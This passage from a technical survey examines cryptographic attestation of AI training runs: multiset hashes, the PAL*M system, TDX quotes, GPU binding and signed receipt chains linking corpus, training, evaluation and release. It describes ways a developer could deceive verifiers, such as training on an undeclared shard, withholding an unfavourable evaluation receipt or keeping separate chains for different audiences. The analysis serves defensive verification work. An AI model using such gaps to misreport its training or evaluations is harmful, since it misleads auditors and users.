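Other ways to combine the hashes take less computation but suit this purpose less well. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), a proposal for checking database tables before release, notes that combining hashes with XOR, a bit-by-bit comparison, is fast but secure only for collections without repeats. Two identical values cancel out under XOR, so after two full passes over a corpus the combined hash would no longer depend on the text. The same proposal adds up record hashes made with a secret key, which is reasonable for a company checking its own tables. Outside verifiers of a training run, however, must be able to calculate the expected value themselves, and the multiplicative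 formula lets them do so because it has no secret key.

### How often the run reads each record

Many training runs go through their data more than once. In the toy example, two full passes give 96 × 96 = 9,216, which leaves a remainder of 25. A verifier who expects 96 will reject the run even though the developer used the right corpus. The verifier must therefore know the number of passes, and for e full passes should raise the single-pass value to the power e.

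Chantasantitam and colleagues are stricter. They state that their method requires the program to read every record exactly once and therefore applies only to operations on a full dataset. Their experiments are consistent with that rule. The fine-tuning dataset has about 52,000 records, and they report a count of about 51,800 for each fine-tuning run, which is close to a single pass.

The formula can handle repeats if the verifier knows about them. Developers often train on high-quality sources several times and the rest of the corpus once. If the run reads the record with hash 7 three times and the others once, the expected value is 7³ × 12 × 30, which leaves 58. For a real corpus, the developer could publish one multiset hash for each source and state in the training configuration how often the run reads it. The verifier would raise each hash to the power of its stated count and multiply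 the results. The published proof covers only a single pass, but a hash that is secure for multisets should also protect a collection with known repeats.

This is harder when a program samples with replacement, drawing each record at random from the whole corpus, including records it has already used. After as many draws as there are records, it will have missed about 37% of the corpus and read some records more than once. The verifier can't predict the product without the random seed or a count of how many times each record was read.

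A run meant to read every record once can accidentally repeat or skip some. PyTorch, the training library that PAL*M uses, has a standard sampler that divides data among workers and, by default, repeats a few records when the corpus doesn't divide evenly. With three records and two workers, it might read the record with hash 7 twice, and the final value would be 66 instead of 96. Other programs discard the last incomplete batch. Open-1B was trained on only 89% of each source, so its run could not have matched a multiset hash of the whole published mix. The verifier therefore needs the exact sampling rule, including what happens at the end of a pass.

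For runs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, with the program checking each record against the published root as it reads it. This would keep D5 out of the run, because its records have no valid inclusion proofs. But a run that used only D1 would pass every check, because the checks don't show that the program read the whole corpus or how often it read each part.

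### Recording every input in order

In PAL*M, the code that measures the data runs in the same virtual machine as the training software. An attacker could use a malformed record to exploit a bug in that software, take control of the program, and replace the running product with the value the verifier expects. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the measured virtual machine behaves as its code prescribes, so their protocol analysis doesn't address this attack.

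Huang and colleagues designed External-Input Attestation for this kind of attack. They place the measuring code at a higher privilege level than the training program, which can't change the measurements even if an attacker takes it over. On AMD SEV-SNP, each input passes through these steps:

1. The host hands the input to the measuring code.
2. The measuring code copies the input into a buffer that the host can't access and hashes the contents.
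3. It adds the hash to a running chain, then sets a flag to mark the input as new.
4. The training program checks the flag, reads the input, and clears both the buffer and the flag.

The measuring code records a malicious input before the training program processes it, so even if the attack succeeds, the final value of the chain will be wrong. The flag prevents the host from restarting the training program on an old input that bypassed the measuring code.

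Unlike a multiset hash, the chain depends on the order of the inputs. To calculate the expected result, the verifier must know every input and its position. Huang and colleagues therefore limit their design to cases where the verifier has the inputs, such as training on a public dataset. For a shuffled run, the verifier would also have to reproduce the shuffle. The chain does not help if the malformed record is in the published corpus, because the measured inputs will then match the expected ones. Huang and colleagues treat faults triggered by expected inputs as a reliability problem, not a security problem.

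They report an overhead of 0.47% for training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a small public set of Shakespeare's writing. They measured this on Penglai, a research TEE for RISC-V processors, in a software emulator without a GPU, so it is weak evidence of the overhead on the hardware that developers use for large models. On a real AMD server, the overhead for two small image classifiers ranged from 0.44% to 5.89% and fell as the batches grew.

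### What the measurement costs

PAL*M's figures are more informative for language models because they come from commercial hardware with a GPU. The table compares running times with and without the measurements. Two of the three tasks use BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. Chantasantitam and colleagues report overhead as a share of the total running time. The last column, calculated from their running times, gives the extra time as a share of the running time without measurements.

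| Task | Data held | Without measurement | With measurement | Share of total | Share of unmeasured run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% | 5.94% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% | 1.42% |
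| Preprocessing 1/100 of BookCorpus | in memory | 236.66 s | 237.70 s | 0.44% | 0.44% |
| Preprocessing 1/100 of BookCorpus | on disk | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% | 60.4% |

The choice of denominator hardly affects the training figures, but it matters for preprocessing. A developer who measures preprocessing on disk can expect the job to take 60% longer, not 38%. All the unmeasured runs already used a TDX virtual machine, so none of the figures include the overhead of TDX itself.

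The percentages vary widely because the tasks differ in how much other work they do on each record. Measuring a record took between 2.29 and 2.57 milliseconds in all the tasks with data on disk, because the program does the same calculation with a 2,048-bit number whatever happens to the record afterwards. GPT-2 training took 43 milliseconds per record on top of 2.44 for the measurement, so measurement was 5.4% of the total. Preprocessing took only 4.09 milliseconds on top of 2.57, so measurement was 39%. Both shares are close to the observed overheads.

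In return, PAL*M needs much less memory. In GPT-2 training, the dataset took up 2.74 GB when the program loaded all of it and 0.04 GB when it read the data from disk. Where the data fits in memory, loading and hashing it once is the better choice, since this adds almost no overhead and also works for several passes.

Multiplying the time per record by the number of records gives a rough estimate for a much larger run. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, divided into records of 4,096 tokens, has about 3.66 billion records. At 2.44 milliseconds each, measuring them would take 8.9 million seconds, or about 103 days, on one processor core. The work can be split among many workers, since each can calculate the product for its own records and the program can multiply these partial products at the end. A thousand workers would need about two and a half hours each. The estimate assumes that a 4,096-token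 record takes about as long to measure as the 1,024-token records in the GPT-2 test, which is plausible if the 2,048-bit calculation takes most of the time.

A faster multiset hash would shorten the measurement further. When Chantasantitam and colleagues replaced the large prime with an elliptic curve, the measurement time for one task fell by 47%. Their simple version takes longer on some records than others, which could reveal something about the data, so they recommend it only for public datasets. The design of Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha avoids that problem.

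Hashing is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to measuring a large training run. Coordinating many machines is harder. The PAL*M prototype has a single GPU, and the only model it trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest to its own part of the data, but they leave open how a verifier should combine the evidence and what happens if some machines are compromised.

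### Connecting the measurement to the published hash

A run that reads its data from the disk reports a multiset hash of token records, but the developer published `h_corpus`, an ordinary hash or Merkle root of raw text. The two values will differ even when everyone is honest, and nobody can convert one into the other without the data. PAL*M connects them with two further attested steps.

The preprocessing step establishes that the tokens came from the published text. An attested program reads the raw corpus, tokenises it and hashes both the input and the output. In the running example, its evidence contains `h_corpus` and `h_tokens`, and the launch measurement identifies the tokenising program. The program has to hash the tokens while they are in protected memory, because if it wrote them to disk first, the host could substitute another file before the program hashed it.

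The other step, which Chantasantitam and colleagues call measurement binding, connects the two kinds of hash. A program reads the token file and calculates its ordinary hash, `h_tokens`, and its multiset hash, `m_tokens`. It then joins the two values, hashes the result and includes that hash in its evidence. A verifier who receives `h_tokens` and `m_tokens` can repeat this final hash and compare it with the evidence to confirm that both values came from the same dataset. Here too, the program must calculate the two hashes from a single copy of each record. Otherwise the host could supply the published data for one hash and altered data for the other.

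With both steps in place, the verifier can follow the data through the run:

1. The preprocessing evidence connects `h_corpus` to `h_tokens`.
2. The binding evidence connects `h_tokens` to `m_tokens`.
3. The training evidence connects `m_tokens` to the base weights, `h_base`.

If the developer adds D5 before tokenisation, the preprocessing evidence will contain a value other than `h_corpus`. If the developer adds it during training, the multiset hash will differ from `m_tokens`.

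Binding took 337.5 seconds for one hundredth of BookCorpus, or 3.65 milliseconds per record for each of eight parallel workers. At the same rate, the whole collection would take about 9.4 hours, which is longer than the GPT-2 training run. But the developer has to bind each dataset only once and can reuse the result for every later run on it. If the corpus is public, the verifier can skip the binding evidence and calculate both hashes from a downloaded copy.

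## Binding the measurements into a signed hardware quote

When the training program finishes, its protected memory holds the multiset hash `m_tokens`, the hash of the new weights `h_base` and several other values. The developer could write the same values into any file, so they become evidence only when the processor signs them together with the identity of the program that calculated them.

### From the finished run to the verifier

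For the training step, Chantasantitam and colleagues fit the usual TDX attestation procedure around the run.

1. The TDX module, Intel's trusted software for managing confidential virtual machines, takes the launch measurement.
2. An initiator, for instance an auditor, sends the name of the operation, a challenge and the inputs. For a large corpus, the request can instead name a place to download it from or a dataset that the developer already holds.
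3. The program measures the inputs as it reads them, trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. It fills the report data with the operation, the challenge, the input hashes and the output hashes.
5. The host carries the processor's report, called a TDREPORT, to the quoting enclave, an Intel program in a separate SGX enclave on the same machine. The enclave signs the contents, which produces the quote.
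6. The host returns the quote to the initiator, along with the weights if they are not confidential. The initiator passes both on to verifiers.

The TDREPORT needs a signature because only an enclave on the same machine can check its authentication code. According to Intel's documentation, the quoting enclave generates its own signing key, and another Intel enclave certifies that key with a key unique to the processor. Intel publishes a certificate for the processor's key, so a verifier anywhere can trace the quote back to Intel. The untrusted host carries the messages and can delay or discard them, but if it changes them, a check will fail. Producing the quote and the GPU's token took about one second in a GPT-2 training run of nearly seven hours.

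The launch measurement covers only the virtual machine's initial contents, so it may not identify the whole program. Intel provides four more registers for software that loads later. By convention, the virtual firmware updates two of them, and the operating system and applications update the other two. If the image fetches the training program after it starts, the verifier also needs the register values.

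### Fitting the values into 64 bytes

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the report data as a concatenation of the values in step 4. A literal concatenation can't fit on TDX, where the field is 64 bytes according to Intel's documentation, enough for two SHA-256 hashes. In the running example, the hashes of the configuration, architecture, tokeniser and base weights take 32 bytes each, a typical challenge takes another 32, and a multiset hash with a 2,048-bit prime takes 256. The total is 416 bytes before adding the operation's name and the GPU token.

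The program therefore has to hash the values together and put only the result in the quote. For the training step, this could be:

`r = H("train" ‖ chal ‖ h_config ‖ h_arch ‖ h_tok ‖ m_tokens ‖ h_base ‖ H(gpu))`

`report data = r ‖ 32 zero bytes`

`chal` is the challenge and `gpu` is the GPU's attestation token. The label "train" prevents anyone from presenting the quote as evidence of some other operation. Each field needs a fixed or stated length, for the same reason as the fields in a corpus manifest. Intel lists holding a hash of a larger block of data among the intended uses of the quote's report data field. The padding also follows existing practice. *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024) includes sample tokens from Intel's and Microsoft's verification services, and both contain a 32-byte value followed by zeros.

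The developer publishes the individual values beside the quote, and the verifier recomputes `r` from them. Suppose the training run also read the undeclared shard D5. The program then calculated a different multiset hash, `m_other`, and used it in `r`. If the developer lists `m_other`, it won't match the value for the published corpus. If the developer lists `m_tokens` instead, the recomputed `r` won't match the quote. Nobody can work backwards from `r` to a missing value, so a developer who loses one, such as the challenge or the GPU token, can no longer use the quote.

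The processor signs whatever 64 bytes it receives and doesn't check that they describe a real run. On TDX, software inside the virtual machine requests the quote through an ordinary programming interface. If the image lets an administrator log in, the developer could start the approved image, skip the training and request a quote over invented hashes, and the launch measurement would still be correct. A verifier who inspects the image should confirm that only the measuring code can fill the report data and that nobody can log in or add programs.

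An earlier system used a similar construction. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, have an SGX enclave sign the following value at the end of training:

`SHA256(SHA256(W) ‖ v_num ‖ SHA256(ds) ‖ client_key)`

W is the model's weights, `v_num` is its version number, `ds` is the training dataset and `client_key` is the public key of the customer who ordered the training. The signature ties one model to one dataset, but the signed message contains no training configuration, architecture or challenge. The messages from two runs with different learning rates would differ only in the hash of the weights, and an outsider couldn't tell when either run took place.

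GOAT's signature also gives a different kind of assurance, because its GPU is untrusted. The enclave chooses each batch of data, and the GPU calculates how the weights should change. The enclave then limits the size of the change, applies it and rechecks a random selection of steps. The limit is meant to force an attacker to corrupt many steps, which makes detection more likely. If the enclave rechecks a tenth of the steps, an attacker who corrupts five escapes detection 59% of the time, but one who corrupts 66 escapes only about 0.1% of the time. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that this method was two to 20 times faster than training entirely inside a TEE. PAL*M relies on the GPU's own protection instead of rechecking steps, so its evidence has to include the GPU.

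### Joining the GPU's evidence to the processor's

A verifier that checks a valid quote and a valid GPU token separately can't tell whether the virtual machine used the GPU described in the token. The quote identifies the virtual machine, and the token shows only that some NVIDIA GPU was in confidential mode with approved firmware. Unless the training program requires a confidential GPU, a developer could submit a token from a properly configured GPU and train on another one that returns false results.

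Including `H(gpu)` in the report data prevents the developer from pairing the quote with a different token later. But it shows only that the program received the token, which could have come from any GPU. The program must also verify that the token describes the GPU doing its calculations.

PAL*M uses session keys to tie the virtual machine to a specific GPU for the whole run. When the virtual machine starts, it and the GPU run a key exchange based on SPDM, an industry standard that lets hardware devices identify themselves and set up encrypted connections. All later traffic between them depends on the resulting keys. If the host switches to another GPU during the run, the new device doesn't have the keys and can't continue the session. Chantasantitam and colleagues state that the quote also covers how the session was set up. Since the GPU driver inside the virtual machine takes part in the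 exchange, the verifier needs a measurement that includes the driver.

### What the formal proofs cover

Chantasantitam and colleagues used the Tamarin tool to check four versions of their protocol, with the dataset in memory or on disk and the outputs public or private. Within the model, an attacker who controls the host, the disk and the network cannot learn the signing keys. If a verifier accepts a quote, the following also hold:

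- The quoting enclave signed it, after checking the authentication code.
- The virtual machine image in the quote was the one that the host installed.
- The program loaded the stated inputs into protected memory.
- The output is the result of the stated operation on those inputs.

These results cover the messages, not the training program. Tamarin represents training as an abstract function that is assumed to work correctly, so the proofs would still hold if the actual program had a bug in its data loader.

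The model also treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single trusted unit. It doesn't include a host that reassigns the GPU, because Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that a GPU can't start in confidential mode without the key exchange. The proofs therefore assume the connection described above instead of testing it. They also assume that equal multiset hashes imply the same sequence of records, which Chantasantitam and colleagues justify with a separate proof by hand.

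A smaller gap is that the model's report has a separate place for each hash, whereas a real TDX quote has 64 bytes of report data for all of them. Combining the values in `r` should preserve the results if the hash function is secure and the fields are unambiguous, but the published model doesn't include that step. It also doesn't cover an attacker who extracts the signing key from the hardware and could then forge any quote.

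### Dating a run that lasts for weeks

The proofs connect an accepted quote to the challenge the program received, but they don't show when anyone chose that challenge. This hardly matters in ordinary remote attestation, because the answer arrives within seconds. But when a training run takes four weeks, what the challenge proves depends on when the program received it.

Suppose an auditor sends a random challenge on 1 March, and the program receives it before reading any records. If the final quote contains the challenge, training can't have started before 1 March. The challenge doesn't show when training ended, because the program might have finished on 10 March and the developer might have held back the quote until the 29th.

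If the auditor instead sends the challenge on 28 March, just before the program requests its quote, the quote can't be older than that. The program was therefore still running on that date, with the results in memory, but it could have finished training in January and waited. A challenge at the end doesn't show when training started. It does show that the machine is responding now, which is useful to someone about to send it confidential data.

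A claim about a past run is better supported by combining a challenge at the start with an independent record of when the finished quote appeared. In the example, an auditor who received the quote on 29 March knows that the whole run took place in the previous four weeks. A run as long as Open-1B's, which took 27.8 days, would almost fill that interval.

The timestamp-based challenge that Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend can replace one from an auditor, but a plain date is too predictable. A developer could train in January with "1 March" as the challenge and publish the quote in March. A transparency log's signed timestamp avoids this. If the program reads one at the start and the developer enters the finished quote in the log, the run can be dated to between the timestamp and the log entry without a verifier taking part.

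Timestamps don't prevent selective reporting. When a finished model answers a single question, a developer can repeat the question using little compute and keep the best answer. For that case, Chantasantitam and colleagues still recommend nonces, which the verifier publishes with an expiry time.

### Tying a signing key to the quote

A program that issues many receipts can create a signing key and use a single quote to show where that key came from, instead of getting a new quote for each receipt. Intel lists this among the uses of report data, although its example is setting up an encrypted connection.

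When the program starts, it generates a private key in protected memory and calculates the matching public key, `pk`. It then requests a quote with this value in the report data:

`r_key = H("receipt-key" ‖ pk ‖ chal)`

A verifier checks the quote once and learns that the measured program supplied `pk`. The verifier can read the program's code to confirm that it generates the private key itself, never exports it and signs only receipts for steps it has carried out. After that, each receipt needs only an ordinary signature check. If the program also signed messages supplied by the host, the developer could have it sign a false receipt.

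GOAT's final message is signed with a key of this kind. The customer has reason to trust the enclave because they attest it before sending it an encryption key for the data. Someone who sees only the signed message would also need evidence that the signing key belongs to that enclave.

A long-lived key is more convenient but more dangerous. The quote describes the program at the time the key was created, so later receipts can be trusted only if the program has remained intact since. An attacker who steals the key can sign receipts with any date. Entering each receipt in a public log limits the damage, because verifiers can then reject receipts logged after the theft became known. The key is also lost when the virtual machine restarts and its memory is cleared. The simplest solution is to generate a new key and obtain a new quote. Keeping the old key would require encrypted storage that only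 the same program can open.

### Many machines, failures and restarts

Large training runs use many machines. Usually, each machine holds a copy of the model and reads part of the data, and the machines average their proposed changes to the weights after every step. Multiset hashes work well here because the verifier can multiply the machines' partial products to get the hash of the whole corpus.

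But combining the hashes isn't enough. Suppose a third machine reads D5 and sends the other two its model updates. Their multiset hashes are still correct because neither has read D5, yet the model has been trained on it. Each machine must therefore reject updates from any machine whose quote it hasn't checked. The final evidence must also list all the participants. A lead machine can, for example, collect the others' quotes, hash the list and include that hash in its own report data.

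A long run on many machines must also be able to recover from failures. When a machine stops, its protected memory is lost, including the running multiset hash, and the program resumes from a checkpoint on the developer's disk. The developer could alter that checkpoint or replace it with one from another run. To detect this, the program can treat each stretch between checkpoints as a separate step with its own signed record. For stretch i, it would sign:

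`s_i = H("segment" ‖ i ‖ c_(i-1) ‖ c_i ‖ m_i)`

The value `c_(i-1)` is the hash of the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, `c_i` is the hash of the one at the end, and `m_i` is the running multiset hash so far. After a restart, the program loads a checkpoint into protected memory, hashes it there and continues only if the hash matches the one in the last signed record. The checkpoint has to include the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the position in the data, or the resumed run would differ from the one the developer declared.

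When the program restarts from a checkpoint, it must also restore the multiset hash saved with it. In the toy example with the prime 101, suppose the program saves a checkpoint after the records with hashes 7 and 12, when the product is 84. It then reads the record with hash 30, which changes the product to 96, and crashes. After restarting, it reads that record again. If it resumes from 84, it ends with 96, which matches the verifier's value. If it resumes from 96, it includes the last record twice and ends with 52, so an honest run fails the check.

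Signing these records takes little time. Hourly checkpoints over 27.8 days would give about 667 records, and even generating a full quote for every record, at one second each, would take about 11 minutes. Hashing the checkpoints takes longer. In PAL*M's quantisation test, measuring an 8-billion-parameter model and its compressed version took 28 seconds, and a training checkpoint is larger because it includes the optimiser's state.

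No published system described here has demonstrated all of this. PAL*M and Atlas both leave distributed training to future work, and Atlas also leaves GPU calculations outside the part of the system it protects. PAL*M assumes that the model's weights fit in the memory of a single GPU, which is 94 GB in the prototype. The largest language models don't fit, so developers split them across many GPUs, and the evidence would have to cover the connections between those GPUs too.

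Newer hardware removes part of the difficulty. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect their design to work with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which succeed the H100 and also have a TEE and built-in attestation. NVIDIA advertises encryption for data sent between Blackwell GPUs over fast NVLink connections, but a verifier still needs software that records which devices took part and combines their evidence.

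### A cheaper root of trust

Developers can produce a weaker form of this evidence without a confidential virtual machine. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a proof of concept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. As the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and important system files. AICert then adds the training procedure, the input data and the finished weights, and the TPM signs the record.

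TPM-based attestation works with ordinary GPUs, which makes it cheaper and easier to adopt. But a TPM doesn't encrypt the computer's memory or isolate the training program from the machine's owner. It can show which software started, but an owner with enough access could later alter the data or weights in memory without changing the start-up record. AICert uses virtual TPMs on machines rented in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a verifier also has to trust Microsoft to run them honestly. This may be acceptable when the developer only rents the machines, but the evidence is much less convincing when the developer owns the data centre.

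Aguirre and Millet say that no third party has audited AICert, so their description of the resulting proof as irrefutable is too strong. They also claim that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, yet they list detecting poisoned models and datasets as unfinished work. A matching hash would show that the run used the declared dataset, but that dataset could already contain a backdoor. AICert covers only fine-tuning and requires training data publicly available online.

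## Linking corpus, training, evaluation and release in a receipt chain

A quote covers one run of one program. After publishing the corpus, the developer in the running example runs five programs, perhaps on different machines and months apart. A user who downloads the result has only the file whose hash is `h_release`. To connect that file to `h_corpus`, the developer needs a record of every step and a way for a verifier to follow each record to the next. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that developers rarely use cryptography to bind their claims about training and release to the relevant files. They propose that organisations check for such a binding before admitting a model to their systems.

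### What a receipt contains

A receipt is a signed record of one step, with these fields:

- `step`: the kind of operation, such as "train"
- `inputs`: the name and hash of everything the program read
- `program`: the program's launch measurement, plus register values for any software it loaded later
- `outputs`: the name and hash of everything it produced
- `quote`: the hardware quote or its hash
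- `prev`: the hash of the whole previous receipt
- `sig`: a signature over all the other fields

The names in `inputs` and `outputs` show how each file was used. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) similarly attaches an unambiguous name, such as `training_data`, to every hash in its records. If a fine-tuning receipt listed `h_test` without a name, a verifier couldn't tell whether the program trained on the test set or only used it to track progress.

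A receipt and a quote can't each contain the other's hash. If the report data held the hash of the finished receipt, the program could no longer add the quote's hash to that receipt. With the receipt key from the previous section, the program avoids this problem by obtaining one quote for the key at the start and putting that quote's hash in every receipt it signs. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) uses the same arrangement for records of single model answers. The draft forbids any other use of the key, so that every valid signature under it unambiguously belongs to a receipt.

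The signature doesn't guarantee that the fields are true. Tsyrulnikov sorts them by how a reader could confirm them. Anyone with a file can recompute its hash. The program reports the `program` field itself, so that field is unconfirmed until the verifier compares it with the measurement in the quote. Nobody can confirm a time that the program read from the machine's clock.

A receipt without a quote is still useful for some steps. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends the claimant model, in which a model's producer signs claims about it and users first decide whether to trust the signer. That is enough for publishing a corpus, because anyone with the shards can recompute `h_corpus`, but not for training, which an outsider can't repeat.

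### Six receipts for the running example

| Receipt | Step | Inputs | Outputs | `prev` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | publish | hashes of D1 to D4 | `h_corpus` | none |
| R2 | tokenise | `h_corpus`, `h_tok` | `h_tokens`, `m_tokens` | H(R1) |
| R3 | train | `m_tokens`, `h_tok`, `h_arch`, `h_config` | `h_base` | H(R2) |
| R4 | fine-tune | `h_base`, `h_instr` | `h_tuned` | H(R3) |
| R5 | evaluate | `h_tuned`, `h_test` | `h_score` | H(R4) |
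| R6 | quantise | `h_tuned` | `h_release` | H(R5) |

R2 lists two hashes of the same tokens, an ordinary hash and a multiset hash, because its program also performs the measurement binding that connects them.

The receipts are linked in two ways. The `prev` field fixes their order. The artifact link shows which file came from which, by matching an output hash in one receipt to an input hash in another. The two links match for most of the table but differ at R6. Its `prev` field points to the evaluation, while its input comes from the fine-tuning in R4, because the quantising program never reads the evaluation score.

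Only the artifact link, which matches a receipt's input hash to an earlier receipt's output hash, shows that one model was made from another. Suppose the developer has a second base model, with hash `h_other`, that was trained on the undeclared shard D5. After the honest training run, the developer fine-tunes this second model instead of the one from that run, and the program issues a receipt with H(R3) in its `prev` field. The signature and the quote are genuine, and every `prev` hash is correct. But the input is `h_other`, and no earlier receipt has that value as an output. A verifier who checked only the `prev` hashes would accept a model trained on D5.

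The `prev` field protects the history against editing. If the developer changes one character of R2, H(R2) changes and no longer matches the `prev` value in R3. Repairing R3 would require a new signature, but the signing key was lost with the training machine's memory, so the developer would have to train again. Artifact links alone would not protect every receipt this way. No receipt uses `h_score` as an input, so the developer could replace R5 with a later, better result without breaking a link.

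An artifact link can also be missing when everyone is honest. A large model usually comes in several files, and Tsyrulnikov's draft allows three ways to hash a model: hashing a single weights file, hashing the files joined in name order, or hashing a manifest of the files' separate hashes. If the training program uses one method and the fine-tuning program another, identical weights get different hashes. Converting the weights to another file format between steps also changes the hash. All the receipts should use the same hashing method, and each conversion needs its own receipt.

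### From a chain to a graph

The `prev` field has room for one hash, but the tuned model is made from two inputs, the base weights and the instruction set. The instruction set may have its own history, for instance if another model wrote the answers. A developer who averages the weights of two fine-tuned models also merges their histories. A linear chain of receipts can list these steps in order but can't show which history each file belongs to.

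One solution is for each receipt to include references to the receipts of all its inputs. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system developed at Intel Labs that does this. After a program's inputs pass verification, Atlas creates and signs a new record containing the hash of each input's record. A verifier can then trace any file back through every branch, as far as the verifier's policy requires.

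Guo and colleagues leave the records unconnected and have the auditor join them afterwards. Their system covers federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. In each round every participant trains on its own data, and a coordinator averages the results. Each task produces a record of its inputs, code and outputs, and the auditor's software turns the records into a graph:

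1. Discard every record whose signature fails.
2. Index the remaining records by their input hashes.
3. For each output hash, look up the records that have it as an input.
4. Draw an arrow from each of those records back to the one that produced the hash.

Applied to the six receipts, the procedure gives five arrows:

- R2 to R1, through `h_corpus`
- R3 to R2, through `m_tokens`
- R4 to R3, through `h_base`
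- R5 to R4, through `h_tuned`
- R6 to R4, through `h_tuned`

The receipt chain also exposes the inputs that no receipt accounts for: the shards, the tokeniser, the architecture, the configuration, the instruction set and the test set. The verifier has to decide which of these to allow from outside the chain. The instruction set deserves the most attention because the model learned from it.

Guo and colleagues describe how different kinds of cheating change the graph. Altered code produces a measurement that isn't on the auditor's list of approved programs. If someone changes a file between two tasks, the next task has an input that no record lists as an output. If a participant changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset hash changes. A skipped step is harder to notice because the remaining records still connect. If the developer promised to filter personal data out of the corpus before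 tokenising it and didn't, all five arrows would still be there. The auditor can detect the omission only by comparing the graph with the one that the agreed procedure should have produced.

Auditing takes little time or storage. For simulated records from 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and building the graph took about 19 seconds on a small virtual machine, and the records took up 162 MB. Producing the records during training reduced throughput by less than 12% compared with unprotected training. However, the training experiments used only four participants, and the largest model was again GPT-2.

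### What an evaluation receipt must bind

R5 as listed above would let the developer choose among several scores to report for the same model. A useful evaluation receipt binds the weights, the test set, the harness (the program that questions the model and marks its answers), the settings and the score. PAL*M includes evaluation as an attested operation, so under the pattern Chantasantitam and colleagues use throughout, the inputs are the hashes of the model and the test set, the output is the result, and the launch measurement identifies the harness. The settings are easy to leave out because a harness often reads them from a file or a command after it starts.

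In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) report scores that show how much the test harness and settings matter. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A version with 4-bit weights scored 51.4%, or 57.4% if the harness left out answers it couldn't parse. The 16-bit version scored 58.9%. They attribute the gap between that and a published score of 66.7% to their prompts, which lacked the five worked examples used in the published test. The 4-bit model's score varied between 48.6% and 52.6% across three set-ups, mainly because the program chose words partly at random. An evaluation receipt should therefore include a hash of a settings file with the prompt template, the number of examples, the sampling rule, the random seed and the rule for unreadable answers.

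The score file should contain the model's raw answers as well as the final score. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), a format for records of AI agent evaluations, defines evidence as sufficient only if it determines whether the reported claim is true, which a score alone does not. In the paper's experiments with simulated buyers and sellers, a verifier started from the recorded outputs and reproduced every later calculation for all 792 records from the language-model experiments, without generating the text again. An auditor who has the raw answers behind `h_score` can re-mark them in the same way without running the model.

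Schnabl and colleagues also deal with the case where the developer won't release the weights and the auditor won't release the questions:

1. A program starts in an enclave on Amazon's Nitro platform and publishes a quote that covers a new encryption key.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with this key, and the auditor does the same with the harness and the questions.
3. The enclave runs the harness in a sandbox, so that malicious audit code or a malicious model file can't tamper with the measurements.
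4. It outputs a single overall result and an attestation that binds that result to the hashes of the model, the harness and the test set.
5. The attestation goes into a transparency log.

People can later use the model through another enclave, which refuses to load weights whose hash differs from the audited one.

The prototype is slow because Nitro enclaves have no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but according to the price table, that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

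### When the score belongs to another file

In the graph, R6 links the downloaded file to R4 and, through it, to the corpus. R5 links the score to R4 on a separate branch, so no receipt directly connects the score to the released file. If the model card puts the score next to the download button, the reader gets the false impression that the receipts connect the two, even though every receipt is valid.

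The quantisation receipt repairs part of this. It shows that a known program made the released file from the evaluated weights, so the developer can't have evaluated one model and released an unrelated one. It doesn't show that the score survived the loss of precision. Schnabl and colleagues use an attestation of the same kind in the opposite direction, to let a provider audit a quantised model and deploy the full one, and they treat the audit as a valid approximation. Their own results suggest caution:

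| Test | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so quantisation may not explain the whole gap. But accuracy fell by 7.5 points while the rate of toxic outputs hardly changed, so a verifier can't correct for the difference by applying the same adjustment to every score.

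The remedy is to run the harness again on the released file and issue a seventh receipt with `h_release` as its input, which takes very little compute compared with training. The new score applies only if users run the file as the harness did. Tsyrulnikov points out that a model hash identifies the stored files, not the calculation, because the software that serves a model may quantise it further or combine operations in ways that change the numerical results.

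### Receipts that go missing

In a hash chain, later receipts protect earlier ones, so nothing protects the last one. If the evaluation goes badly, the developer can withhold its receipt, R5, and hand over only R1 to R4, which pass every check. Once the developer has issued R6, the quantisation receipt, removing R5 would break the chain because R6 contains R5's hash. But quantising is quick, so the developer can run it again with H(R4) in the new receipt's `prev` field and present a chain with no evaluation receipt.

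The developer can also keep two chains. After R3, one branch uses the declared instruction set and goes to the regulator, while the other uses a different set and goes to customers. Both chains are valid from beginning to end. Beshane acknowledges both weaknesses in his system for AI audit records, which groups records into a chain of signed Merkle trees. The holder of the signing key can show different histories to different people or return to an older valid state, and only an outside observer would notice.

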